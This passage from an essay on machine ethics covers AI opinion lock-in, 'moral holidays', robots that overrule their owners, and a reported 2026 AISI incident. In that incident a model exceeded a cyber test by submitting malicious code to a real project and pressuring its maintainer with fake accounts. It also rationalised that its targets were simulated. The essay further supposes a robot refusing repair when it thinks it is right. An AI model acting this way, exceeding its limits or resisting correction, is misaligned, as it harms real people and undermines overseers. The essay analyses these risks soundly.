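A machine can also slow moral change by repeating people's opinions to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of users estimating a quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and tells an AI what they believe. The AI combines the answers and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

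Whether this leads them astray depends on how much the users and the AI trust each other. The group is certain to miss the truth if:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 0.1 means giving somebody's evidence a tenth of the weight they claim for it. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in both directions, multiplying the number of users by the two trust values gives exactly 1, and the group still reaches the truth. With a trust of 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the group becomes confident of something false. The model leaves out fact-checking and other sources of correction, and people may trust an AI less when they know it speaks for a very large group.

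The researchers also used a small language model to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person repeatedly consulted an apparent expert whose views actually came from the group. On all four topics, including whether a shrinking population would benefit the young, the group's opinion settled near one extreme.

Evidence from real users is mixed. In a year of ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Variety also turned downward at each of the three model updates Qiu and colleagues could examine, though they aren't sure why. Less variety can also be an improvement, since a society that agrees slavery is wrong has fewer opinions about it than one that is still arguing.

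### Moral holidays

Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, fears that people who leave moral questions to machines will lose the habit of asking them. She borrows the term "moral holidays" from the philosopher William James, and worries that people might be unable to return from one because their "moral muscles" had wasted away. This could happen even if the machine's answers were good, because people would follow them without understanding why anybody had asked the question.

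She also thinks a system that infers values from behaviour will tend to preserve whatever most people do, because it is unlikely to notice the significance of an isolated act of civil disobedience. The robot waiter similarly missed the significance of the excluded woman's explanation when it recorded it as a single 0.

Delacroix offers no measurements of moral muscles. People have always left some moral questions to priests, judges and parents, and she accepts that they need to rely on authorities to some extent. A care robot is a new kind of authority, though, because it may act on its answer before anybody has thought about the question. If it quietly brought the neglected resident her painkiller every night, the resident would be better off, but nothing would prompt the night staff to ask why they had been ignoring her.

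For this reason Delacroix prefers systems that help people decide and regularly surprise them. The care home's software could show the staff each morning, for example, that one resident had asked for pain relief six times and received it once. The staff would then have to notice, though they could still choose not to help her.

### A machine that overrules people

A machine that prompts people does less damage when it is wrong than one that overrules them. The robot waiter knows 199 harmless customs and one harmful one. Suppose it gained a very good ability to judge them, so that it had a 95% chance of condemning the harmful custom and only a 5% chance of wrongly condemning each harmless one. On average, it would condemn:

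harmful customs: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

harmless customs: 199 × 0.05 = 9.95

Only about 9% of the machine's objections would be right. If it only raised them, its owner would have to answer some needless questions about forks. If it acted on them, it would disrupt about ten harmless customs for a good chance of ending one bad one. That could still be worthwhile if the bad custom were slavery, but some of the machine's mistakes could also be grave.

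Objecting to a wrong achieves little when the people listening benefit from it. The slaveholders would probably have decided that their robot was faulty and sent it for repair. Hooker thinks a fully autonomous robot would consent to repair, since it can't carry out its duties if it is defective. But it would consent only if it agreed that it was defective. A robot that rightly condemned slavery would have good reason to refuse, but a robot that wrongly believed its owners were monsters would refuse too, thinking it had the same reason.

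Hooker allows people to restrain a robot to stop it from acting unethically, but that doesn't help when the owner and the robot disagree about which of them is acting unethically. Delacroix expects such disagreements to become harder to resolve. People often change their moral views when something surprises them out of a habit, and she doubts that machines have habits in this sense. Machines' moral views would therefore change by a different process, until people could no longer understand those views. She wrote before today's language models, which learn so much from human writing that they may stay closer to human ways of thinking than she expected.

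### Knowing better and doing it anyway

A machine that found a hidden evil would still have to act on it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

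Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. While working, it often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. AISI reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

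The model evidently had the relevant moral knowledge, since it could give the right answer when asked. Perhaps the question didn't come up during its task, much as the models in the NormAct test often failed to recognise that a scene called for a norm they knew. Its remarks about simulation suggest something worse. Someone can hold a principle against harming people and still attack a person they believe isn't real, and slaveholders used much the same excuse.

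The conditions were unusual, because the model's task was to break into a network. In the recreated tests, the model was also right that the people were simulated, though its reasons were bad. But in the original incident the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. Such justifications would also be a problem for Hooker's plan to test a machine's reasons, since the tests would have to catch false factual beliefs as well as incoherent principles.

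### What the makers can still promise

The more freely a machine may revise its norms, the less its makers can guarantee about its behavior. A manufacturer can promise that a bath tap with a fixed maximum temperature will never scald anyone. If a robot could raise that maximum whenever it found a good enough reason, the promise would depend on how well the robot reasoned, and the manufacturer could test its reasoning only on questions whose answers someone already knew.

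Designers could try to keep part of the guarantee by allowing revision in only one direction. Arkin's adaptor can tighten a weapon's constraints but never loosen them. A robot could likewise be allowed to extend its concern to new groups but never to withdraw it from anyone. The slaveholders' robot could then have come to protect slaves, and no demagogue could have persuaded it to stop.

The robot's makers would still be unable to predict much of its behaviour, because protecting one group often means refusing something to another. Suppose the robot waiter came to care about cattle and stopped serving beef. Its makers could still promise that it would never care less about any customer, but not that it would bring the customer a steak. Most customers would think the robot was broken, and they would have no agreed test for whether it was broken or had found a wrong they all shared.
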